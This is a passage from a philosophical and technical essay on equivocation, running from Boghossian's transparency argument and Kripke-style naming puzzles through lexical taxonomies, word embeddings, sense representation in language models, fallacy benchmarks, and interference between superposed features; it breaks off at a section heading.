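Peter's trouble is a failure of what Boghossian calls transparency. *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content* divides the thesis into two parts. Transparency of sameness is the claim that if two of my current thoughts use the same concept, I can know this by introspection, and transparency of difference is the claim that I can also know by introspection if they use different concepts.

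An example from Saul Kripke casts doubt on the first half. A man hears Paderewski play the piano and later hears him speak as a politician. Because he doubts that any politician can play well, he concludes that there are two Paderewskis. If the meaning of a name is just the person it refers to, he has one concept and thinks he has two. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls this mistake "univocation", the reverse of equivocation, in which someone like Switched Peter takes two concepts to be one.

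The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. If externalism is true, a person like Peter can have two concepts that he takes for one, and reflection will never reveal the difference.
2. Such a person will make simple invalid inferences that he cannot detect by reflection.
3. Peter is fully rational.
4. A fully rational person can avoid simple invalid inferences by reflection alone.
5. Steps 2, 3 and 4 cannot all be true, so externalism is false.

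Faria (2021) explains in *Time, Thought, and Vulnerability* that Boghossian's argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which assumes externalism and derives something unacceptable from it. Peter's invalid inference is a step in that derivation, not a report that people equivocate in this way. An externalist has to explain the inference away or accept it, but someone who rejects externalism need not believe that it ever occurs.

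The argument depends mostly on step 4. Boghossian defends it by distinguishing between lacking information about the world and mishandling the information one has. Only the second is irrational. If somebody secretly removes my brain and feeds it false experiences, I will have many false beliefs but still be reasoning well. Likewise, a person who believes that water boils at 100 degrees and that H₂O does not needs chemistry to discover that her beliefs are inconsistent, whereas if she believes that water both does and does not boil at 100 degrees, she can discover this just by thinking. Without transparency, this contrast no longer holds, because even a plain contradiction might take empirical research to discover.

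### Keeping Peter's argument valid

Externalists can avoid the conclusion by denying that Peter's "Pavarotti" shifts in meaning. They have much the same options as those for repairing the syllogism about women.

| Who "Pavarotti" refers to | Premise from memory | Premise about yesterday | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavarotti in both | true | false | yes |
| Twin Pavarotti in both | false | true | yes |
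| Pavarotti, then Twin Pavarotti | true | true | no |

Stephen Schiffer and Burge choose the first row. Schiffer discussed the problem in terms of a language of thought, where the threat is that a type of mental symbol is ambiguous although each of its tokens, or individual occurrences, has a definite reference. His reply, which Burge developed, is that tokens within one piece of reasoning do not get their references separately. In "Laura was confident that she would get the prize", the word "she" refers to Laura because it depends on the name before it. Peter's second "Pavarotti" depends on the first in a similar way, as if he had thought "and the singer I heard yesterday was him". His argument is then valid but has a false premise, because he has mistaken one singer for another, as anyone might.

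Burge's version depends on "preservative memory", which carries the content of an earlier thought forward without the thinker having to identify it. Peter doesn't need to work out which Pavarotti he used to think about any more than a speaker needs to work out whom "she" refers to.

On Burge's account, Peter no longer knows which argument he is making. When he thinks "the singer I heard yesterday is Pavarotti" on his way home from the concert, the thought is about Twin Pavarotti and is true. When he thinks it after recalling the lake, it is about Pavarotti and is false. He can't tell these thoughts apart. De Sá Pereira (2019) concludes in *Dangerous Liaisons* that even if Burge is right about memory, the reasoner is blind to his own reasoning. Faria compares preservative memory to a blind man picking a marble from a box of marbles that differ only in colour. The man is holding a particular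 marble but can't say which. Burge's account also needs an intact causal chain from the old thought to the new one, and whether the chain is intact is an empirical question.

Peter Ludlow and Michael Tye favour the second row. Ludlow thinks memory serves to provide information about the past in terms of one's present environment, so Peter's memory is now about Twin Pavarotti. Tye held that each switch replaces the old concepts with new ones. On both views the argument is valid, but an accurate memory has become false just because Peter now lives somewhere else. Faria doubts that this counts as remembering, and his doubt seems right, since the man in the lake caused the memory in the normal way.

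Another proposal keeps the shift and adds a hidden premise, that the man in the lake and the man on the stage are the same. The argument would then be valid, but the added premise would be false. Boghossian objects that Peter couldn't form this thought on purpose, because he doesn't know that he has two concepts to connect. If he formed it by accident, it would look to him like "Pavarotti is Pavarotti".

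There is also a regress, which Faria takes from John Campbell and Kaplan. The hidden premise contains two more tokens of the name. If Peter needed a premise to connect the first two tokens, he needs further premises to connect these to the originals, and so on without end. At some point a reasoner just has to rely on two tokens having the same reference. (The philosopher Ted Parent accepts the regress but denies that it is vicious.)

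### Valid reasoning as a matter of luck

The remaining case is the third row of the table, in which Peter equivocates and could not prevent it by reflection. Sorensen and Faria accept this and hold that success in reasoning depends partly on luck, as moral success may. If two drivers run a red light and a child runs out in front of only one of them, that driver is unlucky, and on their view Peter is unlucky in the same way.

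Faria thinks the science fiction hides how ordinary the problem is. In his example, he pets a friendly golden retriever in a neighbour's garden. A couple of days later he sees a golden retriever there again, this time too restless to come near him, and he infers that some dog in the neighbourhood is both friendly and restless. But the neighbour breeds retrievers, and these were two dogs from the same litter. He takes his reasoning to have the form "a is F, a is G, so something is both F and G", but it actually has the form "a is F, b is G, so something is both F and G", which is invalid.

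The example lets Faria distinguish undetected equivocations that we can hold people responsible for from those that we can't, which Peter's story does not allow. Peter's ignorance is excusable because he had no way of finding out, but somebody who knows what the neighbour does for a living should have thought of a second dog. Responsibility depends on what the person could easily have learned.

Boghossian found it highly implausible that a lucky reasoner and an unlucky one would differ in their capacity to reason. This is a good objection to calling Peter irrational. But one could say that both have the same capacity and that Peter's fails because he is in a bad environment, just as a good archer misses in a sudden gust. This response accepts step 3 and rejects step 4, as Mark Sainsbury and Tye do in a later book.

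Sainsbury and Tye then have to say what makes Peter rational, if avoiding simple fallacies doesn't. They first suggested that he reasonably believes his inferences are valid. Boghossian replies that few people have beliefs about their own concepts, and that this belief would need a further belief to make it rational. Sainsbury and Tye then proposed that Peter merely treats the two uses as the same, without any belief about them, and has no evidence against doing so. But careless people do that too. Boghossian's example is a television pundit who said that he had been on welfare and food stamps and that no one had helped him. The pundit could have caught his mistake with a little thought and Peter could not, but Boghossian thinks that appealing to this difference assumes the point in dispute, which is whether a difference between concepts can be hidden from reflection.

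### A problem for every theory of content?

In *Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed*, Pérez Otero (2014) claims that Peter's case challenges any theory of content, and that externalists have more promising replies to it than internalists, who hold that content depends only on what is inside the thinker. He suspects this is because the example uses a name, and most people's intuitions about names are strongly externalist.

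Boghossian (2014), in *Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"*, concedes that transparency is a problem for everybody but rejects the rest. If only names were affected, he says, externalists could leave beliefs about named individuals out of their assessments of rationality. We already do this with some beliefs about objects we see. A person may believe of one and the same apple that it is wholesome and that it isn't, without being irrational. General terms such as "water" are his real concern, because leaving those out as well would leave almost nothing to assess. His example is:

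- Anyone who floats on water gets wet.
- Pavarotti has floated on water.
- So Pavarotti has been wet.

If Peter bases the first premise on life on Twin Earth and the second on an old memory, "water" means twater in the first and water in the second. The conclusion happens to be true, but the inference still equivocates.

Boghossian also says that an internalist could classify thoughts narrowly, or "syntactically", by something like their shape in the mind. By that standard, Peter uses the same thought-component twice and his inference is valid, which explains very well why he seems rational. Boghossian admits that this approach has problems, and one is serious. The argument about Lake Taupo is valid by the same standard, but if the surroundings determine which man each thought is about, it has true premises and a false conclusion. An internalist must either deny that the surroundings determine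 this or accept a kind of validity that doesn't preserve truth.

### One name for two ants

Peter's case depends on each token of "Pavarotti" referring to a definite man. François Recanati denies that either does. He thinks Peter is so confused about the two men that neither token has a determinate reference, so Peter has no two definite meanings to switch between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this changes the example, since Boghossian stipulated that Peter's new thoughts are about the twin. Still, some cases do seem to fit Recanati's description.

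Joseph Camp invented an example, and *A new kind of semantics for confusion* (2011), a blog post by a former student of his, retells it. Fred buys an ant colony, and the seller tells him that it contains one big ant and many small ones. In fact there are two big ants, Ant A and Ant B. Fred names "the big ant" Charley and goes on to make various statements and inferences about Charley.

Camp (2002) argues in *Confusion* that someone who mistakes two things for one can still think logically, and that we need a way of judging arguments that gives him credit for it. Camp therefore denies that "Charley" is ambiguous and that Fred equivocates whenever he combines something he learned from Ant A with something he learned from Ant B. Fred never gave the name to each ant separately, and he doesn't have two meanings to move between. If the name were ambiguous, most of his arguments about Charley would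 commit the fallacy of four terms, even though he reasons just as a careful person with one big ant would.

Camp denies that confusion is a mental state. He says that when we call Fred confused, we adopt a "paternalistic stance" in evaluating Fred's reasoning. We know about the second ant and Fred doesn't, so we judge his arguments by a more charitable standard. Camp doesn't extend this charity to Fred's beliefs, which he says are neither true nor false. That seems right for "Charley is digging" when only one of the ants is digging, but it is harder to accept for "Charley is an ant", since both of them are ants.

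Since ordinary validity means preserving truth, Camp needs something else for the logic to preserve. He settles on a relevance logic, first-degree entailment, in which a sentence can have one of four values. We can picture these values with two observers, one watching only Ant A and the other only Ant B. Each takes Fred's questions about Charley to be about their own ant, and either may have no answer. A sentence gets a plus if at least one observer says yes and a minus if at least one says no, so it can have a plus, a minus, both or neither. "Not" swaps plus and minus. An "and" sentence has a plus if both its parts do, and an "or" sentence if either part does. An inference is valid if the conclusion has a plus whenever all the premises do.

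Suppose Ant A is only digging and Ant B is only carrying a leaf. "Charley is digging" and "Charley is carrying a leaf" each have a plus, and so does their conjunction. Fred's inference from the two sentences to their conjunction is therefore valid, though neither ant is doing both. In this sense, the logic does not distinguish between the ants. If "Charley" were ambiguous, the same inference would look like a textbook equivocation.

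However, disjunctive syllogism is invalid for Fred, as it was for Nora at the bank. "Charley is digging or asleep" has a plus because of Ant A, and "Charley is not digging" has a plus because of Ant B, but "Charley is asleep" has no plus. This result fits badly with Camp's aim. Ruling out one alternative and accepting the other is good reasoning for anyone with one big ant, so if Fred deserves credit for his other inferences, he seems to deserve it for this one.

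Lewis credits this four-valued system to J. Michael Dunn and Nuel Belnap, among others, and had already discussed it as one version of his logic for people who can't resolve every ambiguity. So we can't settle whether Fred equivocates by looking at which inferences are safe for him. The dispute is about whether "Charley" has two contents or no determinate content, and the working test for equivocation requires two contents.

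### Keeping a concept to one thing

For Ruth Millikan, having a concept of a thing involves being able to recognise it again under different conditions, such as knowing a friend by her face, her voice on the phone and her handwriting. This is a practical skill, and like other skills it can fail when circumstances are unfavourable. Fred fails to use "Charley" for only one ant. Peter could keep track of Pavarotti well enough on Earth, but he can't tell the singer from his twin by the same methods.

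According to Struble (2013), in *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning*, Millikan agrees with Boghossian that content would have to be transparent for us to know by reflection alone that our terms keep their meanings. Boghossian takes this as a reason to doubt externalism. Millikan instead gives up transparency and concludes that reasoning with constant meanings is always partly an empirical achievement.

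Struble thinks both go too far. He proposes that content is "translucent", meaning that a rational person can avoid equivocation by reflection in any normal situation, though not in every possible one. If somebody replaced all the world's tigers with "tiggers", a different species that looks and behaves the same, we might equivocate between the two without being irrational. But Struble sees no reason to let such an abnormal situation determine what we say about everyday reasoning.

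This is more reassuring the rarer such situations are. Burge called equivocation through switching marginal, and David Sosa replied that it isn't for philosophers to judge how often it happens. If Burge is right that content depends on one's linguistic community, it may happen often. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) uses the word "billion" to illustrate how people can switch communities without noticing.

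A billion is a million million in older British usage but a thousand million in American usage. A woman might remember from an old British book that anything more than a billion kilometres from the Sun is farther out than Neptune. She then reads in an American magazine that Saturn is more than a billion kilometres from the Sun, and infers that Saturn is farther out than Neptune. Both premises are true as their authors meant them, but the conclusion is false. Unlike Peter, she could find the mistake with a dictionary, but she cannot tell from her own thoughts that she needs one.

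## Ambiguous words as vectors

A computer program can make the "billion" mistake using only a list of word pairs. Programs build such lists, called taxonomies, by searching web pages for phrases that state what kind of thing something is. For example, a program extracts the link "Michael Jordan is a famous basketball player" from the phrase "famous basketball players such as Michael Jordan". Probase, a taxonomy extracted from billions of web pages, has millions of concepts.

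Much of the value of a taxonomy comes from chaining its links. If Einstein is a physicist and a physicist is a scientist, a program can conclude that Einstein is a scientist, even if no page says so. However, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *On the Transitivity of Hypernym-Hyponym Relations in Data-Driven Lexical Taxonomies*, point out that some chains go wrong:

- Pasta is a dish, and a dish is a utensil, so pasta is a utensil.
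- A water tank is a tank, and a tank is a military vehicle, so a water tank is a military vehicle.
- Einstein is a scientist, and scientist is a profession, so Einstein is a profession.
- A car seat is a chair, and a chair is furniture, so a car seat is furniture.

The pasta chain meets all four conditions of the working test. The program reuses the string "dish", which ends the first link and begins the second. The string means a prepared food in the first link and a piece of tableware in the second. The program doesn't adjust for this, because the taxonomy doesn't record which sense the word had on each page. The conclusion follows only if the two senses are the same. So a system can equivocate without having beliefs or intentions, at least if we treat the strings as keeping the meanings they had on their source pages.

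The other chains show that a failed chain isn't always an equivocation on a noun. One could blame the Einstein chain's failure on "scientist", which can mean a person or a profession, or equally on "is a", which first places a man in a group and then says what sort of thing the group is. In the last chain, "chair" seems to have only one sense, and the failure more likely arises because "a chair is furniture" is true of typical chairs but false of some others. A link can also be plainly wrong. Liang et al. (2017), in *Graph-Based Wrong IsA Relation Detection in a Large-Scale Lexical Taxonomy*, looked for links that form cycles and used them to remove 74,000 relations from Probase as wrong, with 91% accuracy.

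To study failures caused by ambiguity, Liang and colleagues used WordNet, a hand-compiled dictionary that lists each word's senses separately. They took ambiguous words such as "tank" and joined a link into the word with a link out of it. They labelled the chain valid if both links used the same sense of the word and invalid otherwise, which produced 9,900 valid chains and 9,400 invalid ones. The near-even split comes from the construction, so it doesn't measure how often chains fail in ordinary use.

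They then trained a classifier to tell valid chains from invalid ones using evidence from Probase and WordNet. One useful clue was the share of a thing's "siblings" that the taxonomy also places under the proposed category, which averaged 13.2% for valid chains and 1.5% for invalid ones. For example, if most other dishes were utensils, pasta would probably be one too. Another clue was the number of senses of the middle word, although its strength may come partly from how they built the data. A word with two senses gives two matched pairings and two mismatched ones, while a word with five gives five matched and twenty mismatched. The best classifier was right about 92% of the time.

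A program with such a classifier adjusts for shifts in meaning without identifying which sense a word has. Liang and colleagues used a version of it to add 3.86 million links to Probase, and 92.5% of a random sample of 200 were correct. If the sample is representative, nearly 300,000 of the added links are wrong.

The alternative is to label every word with its sense, as WordNet does, so that "dish" the food and "dish" the utensil are different vehicles and the chain never forms. Liang and colleagues think this is impractical for millions of concepts. They also doubt that every word has a definite list of senses. Office chairs, benches and car seats might each need their own sense of "chair", and eventually every object would have its own concept, which would make generalisation impossible.

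### One vector for each word

In the early 2010s, many language programs represented each word by a single vector, however a text used it. A popular method called skip-gram adjusted the vectors until they predicted which words occur near each other. It estimated the probability that word c occurs near word w as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(w)·v(c)))

where v(w)·v(c), the dot product, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Words that turn up in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors.

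Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space*, explain why a single vector is a problem for an ambiguous word like "plant". The vector is roughly an average of the word's uses in fields such as biology, manufacturing and power generation. "Pollen" should be near "plant" because of one sense and "refinery" because of another. But the distance between "pollen" and "refinery" can't be greater than the sum of their distances from "plant", so training pulls the two unrelated words together.

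The same limit holds for angles. Suppose "plant" has a cosine of 0.8 with each of the other words, which is an angle of about 37 degrees. The angle between "pollen" and "refinery" is then at most 74 degrees, so their cosine is at least 0.28. In general, if the cosines with "plant" are a and b, the minimum is

ab − √(1 − a²) √(1 − b²)

which here is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Two dimensions are enough to reach it, with "plant" at (1, 0), "pollen" at (0.8, 0.6) and "refinery" at (0.8, −0.6).

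The limit matters only when the similarities are high. If an ambiguous word has a cosine of 0.9 with each of two neighbours, the neighbours' cosine with each other must be at least 0.62. When both cosines fall to about 0.71, that minimum is zero, and "pollen" and "refinery" can be perpendicular. The average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length also has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them, so averaging two unrelated senses doesn't force their neighbours to be similar unless training draws both neighbours closer to the average than that.

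Even then, a cosine of 0.28 between "pollen" and "refinery" means only that the two can't be as dissimilar as they should be. A false conclusion requires a further step that treats similarity as transitive. For instance, a search program might accept any pair with a cosine above 0.75 as related, go from "pollen" to "plant" and from "plant" to "refinery", and return pages on oil refining to someone with hay fever. Like the program that classified pasta as a utensil, it would be chaining through an ambiguous word. If it compared "pollen" with "refinery" directly, it would reject the pair, because 0.28 is below the threshold.

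It is also unclear what the vector for "plant" means. A taxonomy has separate links, each with a definite sense. Skip-gram blends all the word's uses into one vector before any program uses it, which makes "plant" rather like "Charley", the name Fred unknowingly used for two ants. If the blended vector has no determinate content, the search program still makes a mistake, but it isn't clear that the content has shifted.

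Neelakantan and colleagues gave each word several vectors instead of one. For every occurrence of a word, their method averages the vectors of the surrounding words, picks the sense whose past surroundings were most similar, and adjusts only that sense's vector. With a single vector, "apple" had "blackberry", "macintosh", "acorn" and "pear" among its nearest neighbours. With three vectors, one was nearest to "pear" and "honey", another to "microsoft" and "activision", and the third to "macintosh" and "pc". The researchers had fixed the number at three in advance. A version that set the number automatically found only two senses of "apple", the fruit and the computer company.

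### How context separates the senses

A transformer needs no list of senses, because the contextual embedding of a word already differs from one passage to the next. If "bat" starts as x₀ and three layers add the updates u₁, u₂ and u₃, the result is

x₀ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃

Two occurrences of "bat" differ only in their updates, apart from any information about position. The parts they share, including x₀, stay in the sum unless some layer subtracts them.

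*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the vectors for the same word in pairs of sentences that use it in different senses, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". In the three models studied, the largest with 32 billion parameters, the vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. However, the models' predictions of the next word differed most in the final layers.

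These findings are compatible, because two vectors can have a high cosine and still differ in the respect that matters. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a later step that uses only the second number gets opposite results. A cosine of 0.9 was enough to make the argument about Ann, Ben and Cy invalid, and this example shows that even a cosine of 0.98 is not evidence that two senses have merged.

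Scott and colleagues also tested whether the late vectors affect the output. They used an interchange intervention, which copies an internal activation from one run of a network into another, and report that the late-layer differences determine the prediction. One of their sample pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", is puzzling. These models process text from left to right, so "bank" has the same vector in both sentences and copying it across can't change anything. The researchers kept only pairs with clearly different next-word predictions, which should have excluded this one if they compared the predictions at "bank".

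*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It trained probes to identify word senses from each layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The probes did worse in the middle layers than in the early ones, and only partly recovered in later layers. But the two experiments measured different things. Scott and colleagues measured the distance between two vectors, which can depend on more than the sense of one word, since sentences can differ in many other ways. The Gemma probes had to pick from the 1,000 most frequent senses across all words. A probe can do fairly well at that by identifying the word and predicting its most common sense, and the word is easy to identify in the early layers, which are closest to x₀.

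### What is left of the other sense

If the vector for "bank" in a sentence about a river still resembles the one in a sentence about money, part of the financial meaning might have survived. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that most of what survives is the word itself. They measured how similarly neurons respond in four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
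|---|---|---|
| Same word | most overlap | second most |
| Different word | third | least overlap |

In all nine models tested, with up to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. Measured as a fraction of the range from most to least overlap, the gap between these two conditions falls from 0.74 to 0.29 over the layers of GPT-2, an early language model. The gap stays above zero in every layer of every model, so the influence of the word form weakens with depth but doesn't disappear.

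Neurons that respond equally to both senses carry little information about which one applies. Probes on them identified the sense 42% of the time, close to chance, but identified the word about 85% of the time. Probes on the neurons that distinguish the senses, which made up less than 1% of the total, identified the sense 91% of the time.

This matters for the second condition of the working test. If the part that two occurrences of "bank" share represents only the word itself, it has the same content in both sentences and carries no financial meaning for a later step to misread. A person can notice the word "bank" in a sentence about a river without thinking about money. A later layer could still treat the word form as a cue for the more common sense, and the overlap measurements can't rule that out because they don't show what later layers do with the shared part.

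Ait Hou and Hwa removed neurons from GPT-2 by replacing their activations with an average value. Removing the neurons that respond to one sense made the model noticeably worse at predicting text with that sense and hardly affected the other. Removing neurons whose activations don't depend on sense had little effect on either. The evidence is strong for only one of the two senses, because the effect for the other was smaller than the effect of removing random neurons and could be noise.

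The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a network's activations as a combination of many features, ideally with one meaning each. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for ambiguous words did not separate their senses. One feature responded to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Researchers who find a neuron or feature that responds to both senses of "bank" might attribute this to superposition when it is only detecting the word.

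### Associations that leak into the output

Irrelevant meanings influence what language models write. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) named this effect semantic leakage and found it in every model tested, with more leakage in models trained to follow instructions. As the title suggests, a model given the information that someone likes yellow may be more likely to say he drives a school bus.

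Researchers measure leakage by running each prompt with and without the irrelevant concept. The score is 1 if the output is closer in meaning to the concept when the prompt includes it, 0 if it is further away, and 0.5 if there is no difference. The average over all prompts is the Leak-Rate, which would be 50% by chance. The Leak-Rate measures how often outputs move towards a concept but not how far, so a high rate could come from many tiny shifts.

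*Guilt by Association* (2026) tested whether it matters whom the concept describes. Suppose a prompt says that Anna likes koalas and then asks for Ben's favourite food. Anna's taste in animals is no evidence of what Ben eats, but the Leak-Rate was almost as high when the concept described a different person as when it described the same one, and it stayed above 50% for every model. The presence of the word seems to have been enough to cause the leak, so the models were probably not drawing a bad inference about the person who likes koalas.

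The leakage from "yellow" is not equivocation, because the word means the colour throughout and the answer doesn't depend on taking it in two senses. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) notes that leakage need not produce errors and may even help keep a text coherent. It also compares leakage to a fault in image generators, which can attach words to the wrong concepts. An image generator that drew both an animal and a wooden club for the single word "bat" would be closer to equivocation, because both senses would have reached the output. But a picture has no conclusion that depends on the two senses being the same, so it would show unresolved ambiguity, not a bad argument.

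### Testing models with equivocal arguments

Fallacy benchmarks come closer to verbal equivocation. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) collected 502 posts from a Reddit forum of joke science questions and labelled the fallacies in each. In one post, a man says his doctor told him that he and his wife are going to have a "sun", and asks how to harness its energy. The researchers then asked nine models to name the fallacies.

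On the posts that contained an equivocation, the models included that label between 51% (Llama 3.1) and 89% (DeepSeek R1) of the time, averaging 67%. These figures don't account for wrong labels, so a model that called every post an equivocation would score 100%. This matters because the models also found fallacies in many sentences that had none. Claude 3.7, for example, objected to the advice that beginners should start with a flat board. Xu and colleagues caution that a correct label doesn't show that a model understands the fallacy.

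Spotting a fallacy is also different from resisting one. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark that tests resistance. Each trial begins with a factual question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. It continues only if the model answers correctly (oxygen) and doesn't give in to a bare assertion of the wrong answer (silicon). The model then reads up to three arguments for the wrong answer, all using the same fallacy, and answers again after each. It counts as resisting if it never switches to the wrong answer, even if it expresses uncertainty.

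| Model | Resisted equivocation | Average over ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 89% |

Equivocation was by far the most effective fallacy against the Llama models. Making them larger improved their average score considerably but barely helped against equivocation. The other models did much better. All the models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

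The arguments are not always equivocations in the strict sense. In one argument for silicon, true abundance means standing alone, like gold in a vault, whereas oxygen is bound up in rocks and water. Another redefines abundance as structural necessity. Both redefinitions are explicit, while the syllogism about women works only if nobody notices the change in meaning. A model that accepts the new definition and answers "silicon" is still wrong, because the question was about quantity. In that case the equivocation is between the question and the argument, and it is visible in the text.

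The model might have represented quantity and structural importance separately and given way because the user persisted, so its agreement doesn't show that it confused the two meanings internally. The bare assertion at the start screens out the most compliant models, but it applies much less pressure than three long arguments with invented facts. Resistance is just as hard to interpret, since a model that is certain about oxygen can ignore the argument without analysing it.

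Shen and colleagues studied two trials in which the prompt led the smallest Llama model to a wrong answer. They decoded the activations at each layer into the words the model would have produced at that point. In layers 20 to 25 the top candidates were words like "None" and "neither", and in later layers the wrong answer ranked first. They interpret the middle stage as a conflict between what the model learned in training and what was in the prompt. The method tracks the answer across layers, not the word "abundant", so it can't show whether that word's meaning changed.

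Conversely, a model can distinguish two senses of a word in its answers even when its vectors, compared by cosine similarity, hardly seem to separate them. Scott and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Capone and others asked models to rate how similar two uses of an ambiguous word were. The ratings agreed moderately well with those of human judges but only weakly with the similarity of the models' own vectors.

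## Interference between features in superposition

A network can often use the surrounding words to distinguish the two senses of "bank", which share a spelling. Features in superposition share dimensions instead, and may be otherwise unrelated. When several are active at once, their combined signal can make an absent feature look present, so a later step may respond to a feature that no earlier step produced.

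In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied interference between features in very small networks with artificial data. They generated the data themselves, so they knew exactly which features each input contained, which nobody knows for a real language model.

### Compressing features and reading them back

The input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature's number is zero if it is absent and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

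h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction wᵢ and adds a bias bᵢ. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error between x′ and x.

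Substituting the first equation into the second shows what the dot product contains:

wᵢ · h = (wᵢ · wᵢ) xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, summing over all j other than i

If wᵢ has length 1, the first term is the true strength of feature i, and the rest is interference. Each term in the sum is the overlap between wᵢ and another feature's direction, multiplied by that feature's strength, so it is zero if the directions are perpendicular or the other feature is absent.

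Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network does best by giving the most important features their own perpendicular directions and ignoring the others, so it gains nothing from superposition. Adding a ReLU can make superposition useful because, when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference without adding error. A negative bias lets it remove small positive interference as well.

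In the smallest example, a network stores two features in one dimension, at +1 and −1. It reads either feature perfectly when that feature occurs alone. But if both occur at the same strength, they cancel, so h is zero and the network reads neither. Sharing the dimension lets the network store a second feature, but it can no longer represent the two together.

### Five features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature active 5% of the time. The feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of −0.81.

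Suppose first that only one feature is active, at strength 1. Its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours down to zero, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69, which is too low. The trained networks compensate by adjusting the lengths of the directions.

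Now suppose that features 2 and 5 are active, each at strength 1. They lie 72 degrees on either side of feature 1, which is absent. Their vertical components cancel, so h is (0.62, 0), which points straight along feature 1. The formula gives these readings:

| Feature | Direction | Present? | Dot product with h | After a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | no | 0.62 | 0.31 |
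| 2 | 72° | yes | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | no | −0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | no | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | yes | 0.19 | 0 |

Feature 1 is absent but receives 0.31 from each of the two active features, for a total of 0.62. Each active feature starts at 1 but loses 0.81 to the other, which leaves 0.19. The bias that worked for a single feature then erases both active features and leaves only feature 1.

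Whether the error comes from h itself or from how the network reads it depends on which strengths are possible. If features can have any strength between 0 and 1, as in these experiments, then feature 1 alone at strength 0.62 produces the same vector, (0.62, 0), as features 2 and 5 together, and no later step could use h to tell the two inputs apart. If every feature is either fully on or fully off, only features 2 and 5 together produce this vector. A more elaborate readout could then identify them, and the error would come from reading each feature with a single dot product.

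Networks can tolerate such errors because they are rare. If the five features occur independently, each with a probability of 5%, then 77% of inputs contain none of them, 20% contain exactly one, and only about 2% contain two or more. If each had a probability of 50%, 81% of inputs would contain two or more, and the pentagon would be a poor arrangement. Training minimises the average error, so it favours storing three extra features even though this causes large errors on rare inputs.

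Some pairs of features can also be active together without causing errors. Features 1 and 2 are neighbours, so when both are active, each adds 0.31 to the other. After the bias, both outputs are exactly 1 and the other three are zero. Elhage and colleagues found that training tends to give perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, or directions close to each other if there is no room for that, and opposing directions to features that rarely occur together. The worst interference should therefore come from combinations of features that were unusual in training.

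### A hundred thousand features

Spaces with many dimensions have far more room for nearly perpendicular directions than the two-dimensional plane of a pentagon. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions have an overlap that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

These small overlaps add up. If k features are active at strength 1, the interference in the reading of any other feature has a standard deviation of about √(k/d). With 100 active features and d = 4,096, this is 10/64, or about 0.16. Suppose the network stores 100,000 features and counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. An absent feature is then counted as present if its interference exceeds 3.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.0007. Across nearly 100,000 absent features, this produces about 70 false readings,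 alongside the 100 true ones.

| Active features | Standard deviation of the interference | Absent features read as present | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.3 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 70 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1,200 | 2.4 |

The number of false readings is very sensitive to sparsity. Doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 multiplies the false readings by more than 200. Raising the threshold reduces them but makes the network miss more of the features that are present. With 100 active features and a threshold of 0.7, the network would produce about 0.4 false readings per input and miss nearly three of the active features.

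This calculation assumes that the directions are random and independent of which features occur together, that every active feature has strength 1, and that the network reads each feature by taking a dot product with that feature's direction. It also treats the interference as normally distributed. The directions in a trained network are not random, so the figure of 70 is not a prediction about any real model.

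The Welch bound limits how far training can reduce the overlap between directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) discusses this bound in connection with language models. For 100,000 directions of equal length in 4,096 dimensions, the average squared overlap between two different directions can be at most about 4% lower than for random directions. But training can affect which features overlap most. If these are features that seldom occur together, typical inputs will have far fewer than 70 false readings, though an unusual combination could have more.

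### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

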